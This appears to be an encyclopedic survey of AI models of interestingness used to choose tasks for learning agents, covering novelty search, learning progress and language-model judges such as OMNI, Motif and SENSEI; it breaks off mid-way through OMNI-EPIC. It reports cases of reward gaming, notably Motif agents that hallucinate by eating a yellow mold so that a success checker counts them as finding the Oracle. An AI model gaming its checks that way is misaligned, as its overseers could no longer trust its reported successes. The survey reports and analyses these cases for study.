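# Machine models of interestingness for choosing which problems to pursue

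## Problem selection and the early formulas for interestingness

Problem selection is deciding which task, question or hypothesis to work on. In most machine learning, people choose the problem and a way to score answers, and the computer searches for an answer that scores well. Some AI systems now make part of this choice by rating candidate tasks or research ideas and pursuing the ones they rate highest. The part of the system that does the rating is a *model of interestingness*, which judges whether a task or idea is novel and worthwhile given what the system has already done. Researchers have tried to build such models since the 1970s, first with hand-written rules, later with short mathematical formulas, and in the last few years with language models.

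### Choosing a problem and solving it

Every problem needs an *evaluator*, a procedure that determines whether the system has solved it, or how well. People can give up the choice of problem but keep control of the evaluator, or they can give up both.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a robot in a maze to describe the standard arrangement in evolutionary computation, a family of methods that score a population of candidate solutions and make altered copies of the best ones. People pick the maze and the place the robot should reach, and they write the fitness function, which scores each robot controller by its progress towards that place. The computer searches for a good controller, but it cannot switch to another maze that would be more worthwhile.

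Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, handed over much more of the work, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to choose tasks for a robot they were training in a simulated kitchen. During training, their program gave GPT-4 a list of the tasks the robot did well and a list of those it had tried and could not yet do, and GPT-4 returned three new tasks to try next. In one example, the robot could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and locating the coffee machine. For each task, it also wrote code specifying the state of the kitchen that would count as success. People still supplied the kitchen, the vocabulary for describing it and the instruction to look for "interestingly different" tasks.

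The example also shows why the two jobs need separate treatment. Checking that the potato is sliced can tell us whether the robot succeeded, but not whether slicing potatoes was worth the training time.

The kitchen robot learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) to collect more reward. An agent's *curriculum* is the order and proportions in which it meets its tasks. GPT-4 is a *language model*, a neural network trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue or answer any text a user gives it. A *language-model judge* is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. It can act as an evaluator, which scores finished work, or as a model of interestingness, which scores proposals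 that nobody has carried out yet. *Open-ended learning* is training like the kitchen robot's, in which new tasks keep arriving and nobody fixes a final goal.

In a large class of systems, people write the list of tasks and the reward for each, and the program decides only which task to practise when. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for why even this limited choice matters a good deal. Suppose an agent faces a chain of N tasks and can learn each one only after mastering the one before. At any moment, exactly one unlearned task is within reach. A program that picks tasks at random practises the right one in only one attempt in N, on average. With a hundred tasks, it therefore needs a hundred times as much practice as a program that always picks the right task to get the same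 amount of useful experience, and the other ninety-nine attempts may add noise. A good rule for choosing avoids most of that waste, but nobody knows in advance which task is within reach or, in an open-ended setting, which of the many tasks within reach deserves the effort.

### Rules written by hand

The first attempts to model interestingness used explicit rules. AM, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s to make discoveries in mathematics, used a large body of heuristics, or informal rules of thumb. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, some of these rules guided the program towards fruitful topics, worthwhile experiments and plausible hypotheses and definitions. Others rated the resulting discoveries for utility and "interestingness". AM added the discoveries to its vocabulary of concepts and could use them to explore further.

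AM eventually stopped making progress. Lenat and Brown concluded that it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and that the ones it started with were no substitute. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which partly explains the problem, because a rule that summarizes past successes is weakest in a field where there have been none. Lenat's next program therefore treated heuristics as another subject in which it could make discoveries. *EURISKO* presents the program as an extension of AM to several other domains that learns heuristics as well as concepts.

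It is hard to say how well either program judged interestingness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success because it did interesting and novel things, but a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. Without such studies, one cannot tell how much of the success came from the rules for interestingness and how much from the concepts and search rules around them.

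### Distance from what came before

A formula promises to do without this store of expert knowledge. The simplest one equates interesting with different.

Lehman and Stanley came to interestingness through a problem with objectives. A score that measures closeness to a goal can lead a search in the wrong direction, which they call deception. They illustrate this with the woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, and escaping starts with pushing them together. On an ambitious problem, the intermediate steps may look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only high scorers discards them. Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has produced so far.

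To measure this, the program describes each candidate's behaviour as a point in a *behaviour space* and keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours among the current population and the archive:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour and the experimenter sets k by trial. Suppose a maze robot's behaviour is simply the spot where it stops, and k is 2. A robot that stops 1 metre and 2 metres from the nearest earlier stopping points scores 1.5. One that stops in an unvisited corner, 8 and 10 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores 9 and becomes a parent of the next generation, whether or not the corner is anywhere near the exit.

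Novelty search did surprisingly well in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. In a deceptive maze, it needed significantly fewer evaluations to find a controller that reached the goal than a search that aimed for the goal did. In a second task, it evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those evolved by a search for distance. Lehman and Stanley did not claim that it would work on every problem. Both tasks help novelty search because they allow only a limited number of simple ways to behave, so a search that has exhausted them must move on to more complex ones.

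The weakness of the formula is that its distances depend on how someone chooses the behaviour space, so it rewards whatever differences that choice makes large. Suppose the coordinates are counts of items in an agent's inventory. An agent with ten logs is nine units from an agent with one log, while an agent with one log and its first pickaxe is only one unit away, even though the pickaxe lets the agent mine and the extra logs give it no new abilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the general failure, in which an agent can satisfy a novelty measure by producing many solutions that are superficially different but trivial. *Quality-diversity* methods are one response. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) describes them as looking for a diverse set of solutions that each perform well in their own niche. But judging performance requires a measure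 of quality, which reintroduces an objective.

### Progress instead of surprise

Another line of work treats interestingness as relative to the learner and to their stage of learning. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) traces this idea through Schmidhuber's own systems. The first, from 1990, used a flawed but instructive measure. A network predicted what the agent would observe next, and the system rewarded the agent in proportion to the prediction error, on the assumption that a large error marks something the agent has yet to learn.

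Prediction errors often shrink as an agent learns, but some never do. An agent rewarded for its errors can watch a screen of white noise and collect reward forever, so it has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. Any source of randomness can cause the problem, as can any pattern too complicated for the agent's predictor to learn. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the *improvement* of the predictor instead. The agent then gets no reward for watching noise, because practice does not make noise more predictable.

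The general form of this idea is *compression progress*. To compress data is to find a shorter description of it, and any regularity allows that. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens the description of a great many observations of falling apples and other objects. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, p_old its compressor before some learning step, p_new its compressor afterwards, and C(p, h) the number of bits that p needs to encode h. The curiosity reward is

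$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both compressors must work on the same h, since otherwise the difference would partly reflect new data. If the old compressor needed 1,000,000 bits and the new one needs 990,000, the reward is 10,000. Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate of this improvement, the steepness of the learning curve. A dark room scores zero because its description is already as short as it can be, and white noise scores zero because it can't be compressed. Data scores well when it has a regularity that the agent has not yet learned but can. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing the next song. A song just played ten times holds no more surprises, and one in a completely unfamiliar style sounds like noise. The best choice is somewhere in between, though it stays the best only for a while.

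This definition works better than novelty. It handles the noisy screen, and it should also handle trivial variations, because a tenth log barely shortens the description of anything. Its problems are practical. The system has to run the old and new compressors over its whole history to compute each reward, and Schmidhuber leaves ways of measuring progress that take less computation to future work. The reward can also arrive long after the action that earned it. The optimal rule for choosing actions under this reward can be defined mathematically, but no computer can run it in finite time. The value also depends on the compressor. A very short program can generate the digits of π, but a statistical learner that looks for patterns in frequencies will find none and treat the digits as noise.

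### Learning progress, step by step

*Learning progress* is the version that researchers could run on hard problems. It replaces the compressed history with the agent's success rate on each task and measures how fast that rate is changing.

Choosing tasks by the rate of change in the agent's success rate avoids a problem with choosing tasks of middling difficulty, say those on which the agent succeeds between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Kanitscheider and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Minecraft, where an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there one time in five, its success rate can never exceed 20 per cent, and a rule that selects tasks with middling success rates would have it practise collecting jungle planks long after it had mastered the task. Under the rate-of-change measure, progress falls to zero once the agent has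 learned all it can, because its success rate stops changing.

The success rate, however, has to be estimated from a run of successes and failures. The difference between two estimates made close together in time is mostly noise, but spacing them far apart misses recent change. Kanitscheider and colleagues used two running averages, one fast and one slow, and took the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues adopted this method with one addition, as described below.

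They begin with the addition. Some tasks are easy to complete by accident, so they first measure the success rate t_rdn of a policy that acts at random, and rescale the trained agent's measured rate t_eval against it:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t_{\text{eval}} - t_{\text{rdn}}}{1 - t_{\text{rdn}}}$$

An agent no better than chance now scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

After each evaluation, the program updates two averages. It moves the quick average, p_recent, a tenth of the way towards the new value of t_norm, then moves the slow average, p_gradual, a tenth of the way towards p_recent. Suppose an agent has always failed a task and then starts to succeed every time. After one evaluation with the new success rate, the averages are 0.10 and 0.01. After ten, they are about 0.65 and 0.30, and the gap between them is at its widest, about 0.35. After fifty, the gap is down to 0.03. The measure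 rises when learning starts and falls after it stops, but in this example it doesn't peak until about ten evaluations after the agent begins to succeed.

The third step corrects for this and also tilts the measure towards tasks that the agent can hardly do. It passes both averages through a reweighting function:

$$f(p) = \frac{(1 - p_\theta)\,p}{p + p_\theta(1 - 2p)}, \qquad p_\theta = 0.1$$

The function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but lifts 0.1 all the way to 0.5, so that half of the new scale covers the first tenth of the old one. Learning progress is then the absolute difference between the two reweighted averages:

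$$LP = \left|\,f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\,\right|$$

Take a task on which the slow average is 0.2 and the quick one 0.3, and another on which they are 0.8 and 0.9. The raw gap is 0.1 in both cases. After reweighting,

$$f(0.3) - f(0.2) = \frac{0.27}{0.34} - \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.794 - 0.692 = 0.102$$

$$f(0.9) - f(0.8) = \frac{0.81}{0.82} - \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.988 - 0.973 = 0.015$$

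The rise on the harder task counts for nearly seven times as much. This is deliberate, because Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many things somewhat reliably. They cared far more about taking a new task from almost never to 5 per cent than about improving an old one from 95 to nearly 100. The reweighted gap also peaks sooner. In the example of the agent that suddenly starts succeeding, it peaks at the second evaluation, while the raw gap peaks at the ninth or tenth.

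The same arithmetic explains why success rates are normalised against a random policy. Suppose a random policy completes a task half the time, and the agent's success rate on it has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. The function is nearly flat there, so without normalisation the rise would count for about 0.03. With normalisation the rates become 0 and 0.2, and the rise counts for 0.69. When Zhang and colleagues removed the normalisation in one of their test environments, the agent learned fewer tasks and had lower success rates, over ten runs of each version.

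The measure is an absolute difference, so a falling success rate counts as much as a rising one, and the agent returns to tasks it is beginning to forget. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only improvements, and the agent's skills went through cycles. Practice at collecting saplings kept the agent on the surface, so it lost its underground skills, and the curriculum did not respond until those skills had nearly gone and begun to recover.

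Finally, the program turns the scores into a curriculum, which is a set of probabilities for drawing the next task. It standardises the scores across tasks (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1, and scales them to sum to 1.

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested a learning-progress curriculum on an agent that had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. They counted an item as learned if the agent's success rate exceeded 5 per cent. The agent learned 82 items when it trained with the curriculum and a bonus reward for obtaining items it had not yet mastered. It learned about 70 with the same bonus and randomly chosen tasks, and 17 with random tasks and no bonus. Choosing tasks by learning progress therefore added about a dozen items, though the experiment had only one run per condition (each took 21 days on 32 graphics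 processors).

Learning progress can also reward an agent for mastering trivial tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. If its skill carried over completely, each new arrangement would start out easy and show no progress. But if every arrangement takes a little fresh practice, each has its own success rate that climbs from low to high, and the formula counts each climb as real progress, with extra weight for starting low. Since there is always another arrangement, the agent can keep making this kind of progress forever. The formula is a good test of whether a task is *learnable*, neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its present level, but it doesn't measure whether the task is worth learning. It also needs a list of tasks, because a task has no success rate until the agent attempts it, and no agent can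 attempt every task in an infinite space.

Zhang and colleagues attributed such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They concluded that no hand-made formula would capture what people mean by interesting.

### Can past progress predict future progress?

Some researchers still work on formulas. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, argue that the older measures fail for a different reason. Information gain, learning progress and compression progress can measure how much a system has learned from something only after it has spent the effort, but a system that chooses its own problems needs the estimate beforehand. A second model could be trained to predict progress, but this is awkward because the target changes as the system learns, each data point may require a full training run, and it is hard to tell which example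 in a large batch produced the improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a heuristic for *future* compression progress, and ask when such a heuristic could work at all.

In their abstract setting, every object is a string of bits, and learning about it means finding shorter programs that print it. As the allowed computing time increases, the length of the shortest available program falls in a series of drops, each of which corresponds to finding a new layer of structure. The question is whether a learner that has followed this curve of length against time up to some point should expect another drop.

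The answer depends on what kind of strings the world contains, and they work it out for three standard assumptions, or *priors*. Write g for the distance between the last drop and the point the search has reached, as a measure of the effort since the last discovery, and b for the number of bits in the current best description that still look random. The further saving that a learner should expect, in bits, follows from their three propositions:

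| Prior | Strings it favours | Expected further saving | With g = 10, b = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | short ones | about 2^−(g−1) | 0.002 bits |
| Algorithmic | those that a short program can print | about b² · 2^−(g+2) | 0.25 bits |
| Speed | those that a short program can print quickly | none | 0 |

Under the first two priors, recent progress helps predict future progress. Expected progress halves with every further unit of fruitless effort, so ten more units cut it by a factor of about a thousand. This gives some formal support to the familiar habit of staying with a problem that has just yielded something and dropping one that has yielded nothing for a long time.

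The result relies on approximate formulas that drop logarithmic terms and describe only averages. Strings with a late drop after a long silence exist under all three priors, but they are rare. The scale for effort comes from the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a halting program of a given length can take. That function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the runtimes are physically unrealisable. They ran no experiment on a learning system.

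The speed prior is the most awkward of the three for their case, because the effect vanishes under it. It is the only one that makes long computations unlikely, which seems the natural assumption for a world that real machines have to study. They answer that the real world may fit none of the three. Weather, living things and some mathematical objects, such as the Mandelbrot set, seem to have structure at one scale after another, and in a world of such objects a long record of discoveries would be good evidence of more to come. They call this property scale-free emergence, and acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the conditions under which a prior would favour it. The paper proves that a formula of this kind can work in principle under some assumptions, but leaves open whether those assumptions hold in cases that matter.

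Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object to using a language model's judgement instead. They argue that a model trained on human writing can estimate what a *person* would want to learn next, but a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge might make its best progress elsewhere, and today's language models have no special insight into the limits of their own understanding. This is a fair objection to relying on human taste for ever, but it is weaker in the short run, and one of their own replies weakens it further. They answer the complaint that researchers judge a problem by its content, not by the shape of a learning curve, by saying that knowledge of content amounts to a better prior. A language model's sense of what is worth pursuing is arguably such a prior, distilled from what people have written about what interested or bored them. It is also available now, unlike a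 curve on the Busy Beaver scale. Zhang and colleagues kept learning progress as the test of what an agent could learn, and used a language model to estimate what was worth learning.

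## A language model that labels tasks interesting or boring

Zhang and colleagues expected a language model to have learned from people's writing what they find interesting, and they tested its judgement. In the kitchen described earlier, GPT-4 invented the tasks. In two simpler worlds, people wrote the full list of tasks and the model only labelled each one interesting or boring.

### How a label becomes a curriculum

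The program sends the model a prompt with four parts: an instruction to help an agent learn many different skills, a description of the environment, a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and a list of tasks to judge. The model returns True (interesting) or False (boring) for each task in the last list.

The prompt varied between experiments. For Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They described the environment only as a game whose player wants to learn as many different skills as possible, and added three sample questions with answers. In one, the player can already collect wood. The answers label collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as boring, and making a stone sword or placing a furnace as interesting. For BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, they used GPT-4 and added a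 rough definition of interesting tasks as ones that are novel, diverse, different enough from what the agent can already do, and at least worth learning. They also instructed GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before labelling the tasks.

A single round of questions would not be enough, because tasks on the list can make each other redundant. The program therefore builds up the set of interesting tasks one at a time:

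1. It takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and adds it to the interesting set.
2. It asks the model which of the remaining tasks would bore an agent that can do everything in the interesting set, and labels those boring.
3. It repeats both steps until every task has a label.

Suppose that collecting wood has the highest success rate in Crafter. It enters the interesting set automatically, without the model judging it. The model then marks collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and the next task to enter might be placing a table. The model can only rule tasks out, so a task counts as interesting if the model hasn't marked it boring by the time it has the highest success rate of those left.

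The program then uses the labels to adjust the weights that come from learning progress. It keeps the weights of interesting tasks, multiplies those of boring tasks by 0.001, and rescales everything to sum to 1. Suppose three tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model labels only the second interesting. The adjusted weights are 0.0005, 0.3 and 0.0002. Dividing each by their total, 0.3007, gives probabilities of about 0.17, 99.77 and 0.07 per cent. The first task's share of the agent's practice therefore falls from half to about one attempt in 600. Because the labels are binary, they don't rank the interesting tasks, and learning progress still determines how the agent divides its time among them.

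### Results on fixed lists

For the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the game's 15 tasks that have nothing to do with survival, such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe, and classed them as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats of the 15, such as collecting seven pieces of coal or making three iron pickaxes. They also added 1,023 impossible tasks, which were only placeholders for which the program recorded a success rate of zero. The BabyAI list had 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of one to five instructions such as "go to some object, then open some door".

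They compared three curricula: random choice, learning progress alone, and learning progress with the model's labels. Each had ten training runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned once the agent's success rate on it reached 20 per cent. The median numbers of tasks learned were:

| Task list | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 1,128 tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
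| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, all 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The Crafter setup almost guaranteed that random choice would do badly, since about nine draws in ten landed on a placeholder, so the comparison with learning progress is more informative. The labels raised the agent's average success rate on the 15 interesting tasks from 52 to 78 per cent. They also helped with the boring tasks. Subtracting the medians suggests that the agent learned about 68 of these with the labels, though it hardly practised them, and 46 without. This is probably because skills carry over. An agent that can reliably find and mine one piece of iron can often mine two. If so, the repeated tasks were redundant and the labels were correct.

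The gains in BabyAI were statistically reliable but small. With the labels, the average success rate over the whole list was 0.75 per cent, against 0.59 per cent for learning progress alone. In Crafter, the advantage remained when Zhang and colleagues restored the enemies and the need for food, though this test was shorter and had three runs per method.

They also trained agents with an *oracle*, a set of labels they wrote by hand, in place of the language model. In Crafter, they labeled the 15 chosen tasks interesting and everything else boring. In BabyAI, they labeled only single instructions interesting. They compared the two sets of agents at four points in training, and only one difference was statistically significant. They took this as a sign that language models can capture key aspects of what people find interesting.

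### Redundancy and worth

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting and made the boring ones by repeating them. The sample answers in the Crafter prompt also showed GPT-3 that repeats of a mastered task are boring. The near-tie with the oracle in Crafter therefore shows that GPT-3 could take a rule from a few examples and apply it to a task list built around the same rule.

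One of their control experiments also supports this. They replaced GPT-3 with a program that turns each task description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. The program clustered the descriptions and treated a task as boring if it shared a cluster with one already chosen. This is close to novelty search applied to task descriptions, and it doesn't assess whether a task is worthwhile. Yet when the boring tasks were all repeats, it did about as well as GPT-3, with no significant difference on any measure. Recognizing similar descriptions, such as "collect 3 wood" and "collect wood", was enough to succeed on that list.

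The embeddings did worse than GPT-3 when the list also contained compounds, which join two of the 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The program can overrate a compound because its long sentence looks unlike either half, and underrate "collect coal" because it looks much like "collect wood". GPT-3 could consider what the agent could already do. After 30 million steps, agents using its labels had learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. GPT-3 was clearly better than measuring distances between sentences, but only at detecting redundancy.

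GPT-3's labels gave almost no overall benefit once the task list included synonyms. Zhang and colleagues gave every task five extra names, so that "gather wood" had the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled the renamed tasks boring, as most people would. But the agent received only a record of the words in each task's name. Nothing connected "gather" to "collect", so it had to learn the meaning of each name separately. Zhang and colleagues had introduced synonyms as another kind of boring task, yet their oracle counted synonyms of the 15 tasks as interesting. Agents with GPT-3's labels learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When they added to the prompt that the agent had no prior knowledge of language and perceived synonyms as completely different tasks, GPT-3 reversed its labels and the agents learned 393 tasks.

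This result is more informative than the near-ties because a sensible human judgement was wrong for the learner. It is a small, concrete case of Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection that a machine may need to learn different things than a person does. A short addition to the prompt fixed the problem, but the people who wrote it understood how the agent worked and knew from an oracle that something was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found signs that a model could detect the problem itself. When they showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, both models changed their labels. These were isolated examples, and the researchers trained no agents on the revised labels.

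Testing whether the model can judge a task's worth would require tasks that are new, learnable and pointless, such as walking in a figure of eight around a table. The experiments on fixed lists included no such tasks. Every boring task was boring because it overlapped with another task on the list, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model can recognise a pointless task that resembles nothing else.

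### Letting the model write the list

In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 had no prepared list of tasks and no sample answers, and it had to propose tasks that were both learnable and interesting. The program added its proposals to a growing list and used learning progress to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for counting a task as learned to a success rate of 60 per cent. After a million steps, the agents had learned a median of 13 tasks, compared with 2 for agents using learning progress without GPT-4's proposals and none for agents choosing at random, again over ten runs each.

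The two weaker methods took their tasks from a random generator, which combined up to ten random states of the kitchen and discarded only impossible ones, such as picking up the fridge. One task required the agent to lift an egg and break it, move a potato to the sink and cut up some bread. An agent that can't yet pick up an apple has little chance of doing that. GPT-4's lead could therefore come largely from proposing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it had no group of agents whose tasks came from a model instructed to make them learnable but not interesting.

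Each method's score also counts successes on a different list of tasks, because Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks it had sampled. That is hard to avoid when the number of possible tasks is infinite. But it means locating a coffee machine would add as much to the score as slicing a potato, and they report no human ratings of how worthwhile the 13 tasks were. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 can keep an agent supplied with tasks the agent can learn, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 can judge which tasks are interesting.

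### Turning preferences into a reward

OMNI uses the model's judgement to filter tasks, but still rewards the agent for completing them. Zhang and colleagues warned that any such judge would show faults once a system optimised against it, and suggested correcting it with human feedback. Other researchers have nevertheless used the judgement itself as the reward, which suits an agent that explores with only a stream of observations and no list of named tasks.

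Asking a large model about every observation would be slow and expensive. *Distillation* avoids this by having the large model judge a sample of observations in advance and training a small network to reproduce its preferences. The small network then scores whatever the agent encounters. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Motif*, using NetHack, a difficult game about exploring a dungeon and fighting monsters. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. For each of about 500,000 pairs of observations, they asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message was better or whether neither was.

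The small network gives each message a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely the large model should be to prefer one message to the other:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If the network scores "The door opens" at 2 and "It's solid stone" at 0, it predicts that Llama 2 will prefer the door about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make Llama 2's recorded choices as probable as possible, and moves the two scores closer together when Llama 2 chose neither message. An agent could still collect reward by triggering the same message repeatedly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore set low scores to zero and divided the rest by $N^\beta$, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If β is 1, the reward for a message that has appeared four times is a quarter of its original score.

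Motif introduced the technique, but it prompted Llama 2 to judge good play and progress, which is not quite the same as interestingness. In most experiments, the prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. Still, many of the highest-scoring messages were about exploration, such as finding a hidden passage. Agents trained only on a reward based on Llama 2's preferences got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters and stayed alive longer, while the agents trained on the score rushed down into the dungeon.

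In another NetHack task, agents had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this without human demonstrations. Agents trained on Motif's reward combined with a reward for finding the Oracle succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but they almost never went past the first level. They had learned to kill a monster called a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which made them hallucinate. If they then stayed peacefully near another monster, it might look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle. Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that work as intended separately can produce unintended behaviour together. When they reworded the prompt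 without much changing its meaning, the agents learned to go down and look for the Oracle.

### Rewarding interesting scenes

In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 about interestingness directly and showed it pictures instead of text messages. They compare GPT-4 to an "artificial caregiver" who tells a child which scenes seem interesting.

Sancaktar and colleagues first had an agent collect images for GPT-4 to judge. The agent used Plan2Explore, an existing method that sends it towards situations where several networks make different predictions about what will happen next. GPT-4 then chose the more interesting image in each pair. They collected 100,000 pairs for each of two tasks in MiniHack, a simplified NetHack, and 200,000 for Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. Each judgement cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents, so 200,000 of them cost $400 to $800. They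 then trained a small network on these preferences, as in Motif.

A new agent then explored with this network as a source of reward. As it went, it trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and the world model also learned to predict the interestingness score. The agent could therefore judge situations that it had only imagined. Its reward for exploring combined the predicted interestingness, r_sem, with the disagreement between predictive networks, r_dis:

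$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

The weights α and β depend on how interesting the agent's current state is. In the main Robodesk experiment, α was 1 and β was 0 until the interestingness score reached roughly the top quarter of recent values. Above that threshold, α dropped to 0.1 and β rose to 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. When the arm waves in empty air, with an interestingness of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.5, the agent earns 0.2, so it gains by moving somewhere more interesting. When the gripper is on the drawer, with an interestingness of 0.9 and the same disagreement, the agent earns 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59. Most of that reward comes from disagreement, which encourages the agent to try new actions with the drawer.

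The distilled reward doesn't account for what the agent has already done, so it scores the hundredth sight of an open drawer the same as the first. The disagreement term therefore has to reward novelty. Sancaktar and colleagues showed how much that term matters by removing it. In a MiniHack task where the agent had to find a key and open a chest, the agent often brought the key to the chest and then hovered nearby, because standing there already scored as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

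Over ten runs in MiniHack, agents with both terms picked up keys and opened locked doors and chests more often than agents using Plan2Explore. They also completed the tasks more often, although they received no reward for doing so. Over three runs in Robodesk, they interacted more with most of the objects, while agents using Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm.

The exploration also helped with later learning. Agents that started from SENSEI's world model learned the MiniHack tasks faster than agents that started from Plan2Explore's or from scratch. In one task, Sancaktar and colleagues report a roughly hundredfold improvement over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without a world model, which needed more than 20 million steps. That figure seems to exclude the exploration steps, since a hundredth of 20 million is 200,000 and the agent had already explored for 500,000. The comparison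 with the other world-model agents is fairer.

Some of this success came from people's ideas of what is interesting. The Robodesk prompt told GPT-4 that holding or pushing objects was interesting and that a retracted arm was not. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore tried a second version, in which GPT-4 was first shown a picture of the desk and described what would be useful and interesting to explore there. The agent interacted with the objects about as often as before. This is better evidence than OMNI's fixed lists that the standard can come from the model, since nobody had told GPT-4 that handling objects was interesting. The test still depended partly on the researchers' ideas. They had used hand-written rules to select Robodesk image pairs that contrasted interesting with uninteresting behaviour, and the second version appears to have used the same data. They also measured success by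 counting interactions with objects, which is their own idea of interesting behaviour.

The agent interacted with the objects more often when hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 altogether, so GPT-4's preferences were a noisier guide than the rules. The agent's behaviour also depended on the starting pictures. Some came from Plan2Explore, which stretched out the arm and sometimes closed the sliding cabinet or knocked a block off the desk. With these pictures, the agent trained on the hand-written rules concentrated on the cabinet and that block. It spent more time on the ball, the drawer and another block when the pictures came from a method that had produced more complex behaviour. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the process, with GPT-4 judging new pictures from each round of exploration, so that the agent can build up to more complex behaviour.

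## A model that invents tasks in code and screens them against an archive

All of these agents learned in worlds that people had built. GPT-4 could give the kitchen robot the task of slicing a potato, but it couldn't add a second room or a moving obstacle. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by having language models write each environment as Python code, including the objects, the reward and the test for success. Python can in principle express any environment a computer can simulate, but the code ran inside one physics simulator, and most experiments used a robot modelled on R2D2 that could only drive forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing.

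A larger space of tasks makes the choice harder, because many of the environments one could write are trivial, impossible or near-copies of each other. OMNI-EPIC therefore keeps a *task archive*, a record of the tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. It draws on this archive to generate tasks and compares them with the archive to judge whether they are new.

### From an old task to a new one

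The archive starts with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that agents have learned and five that they have failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of each task's description and code.
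2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads these examples and proposes a new task in words. The prompt asks for a task that is both learnable and interesting.
3. The same model writes the environment in Python. Separate functions set up the world, move it forward in time, calculate the reward, end the attempt and check for success.
4. If the code doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model for repair. After five failed repairs, it drops the task.
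5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The program discards the task if the answer is no.
6. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy of the most similar task that an earlier agent learned.
7. The success check determines whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, a model revises the environment, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the agent tries again. When the permitted revisions run out, the archive records the task as a failure.

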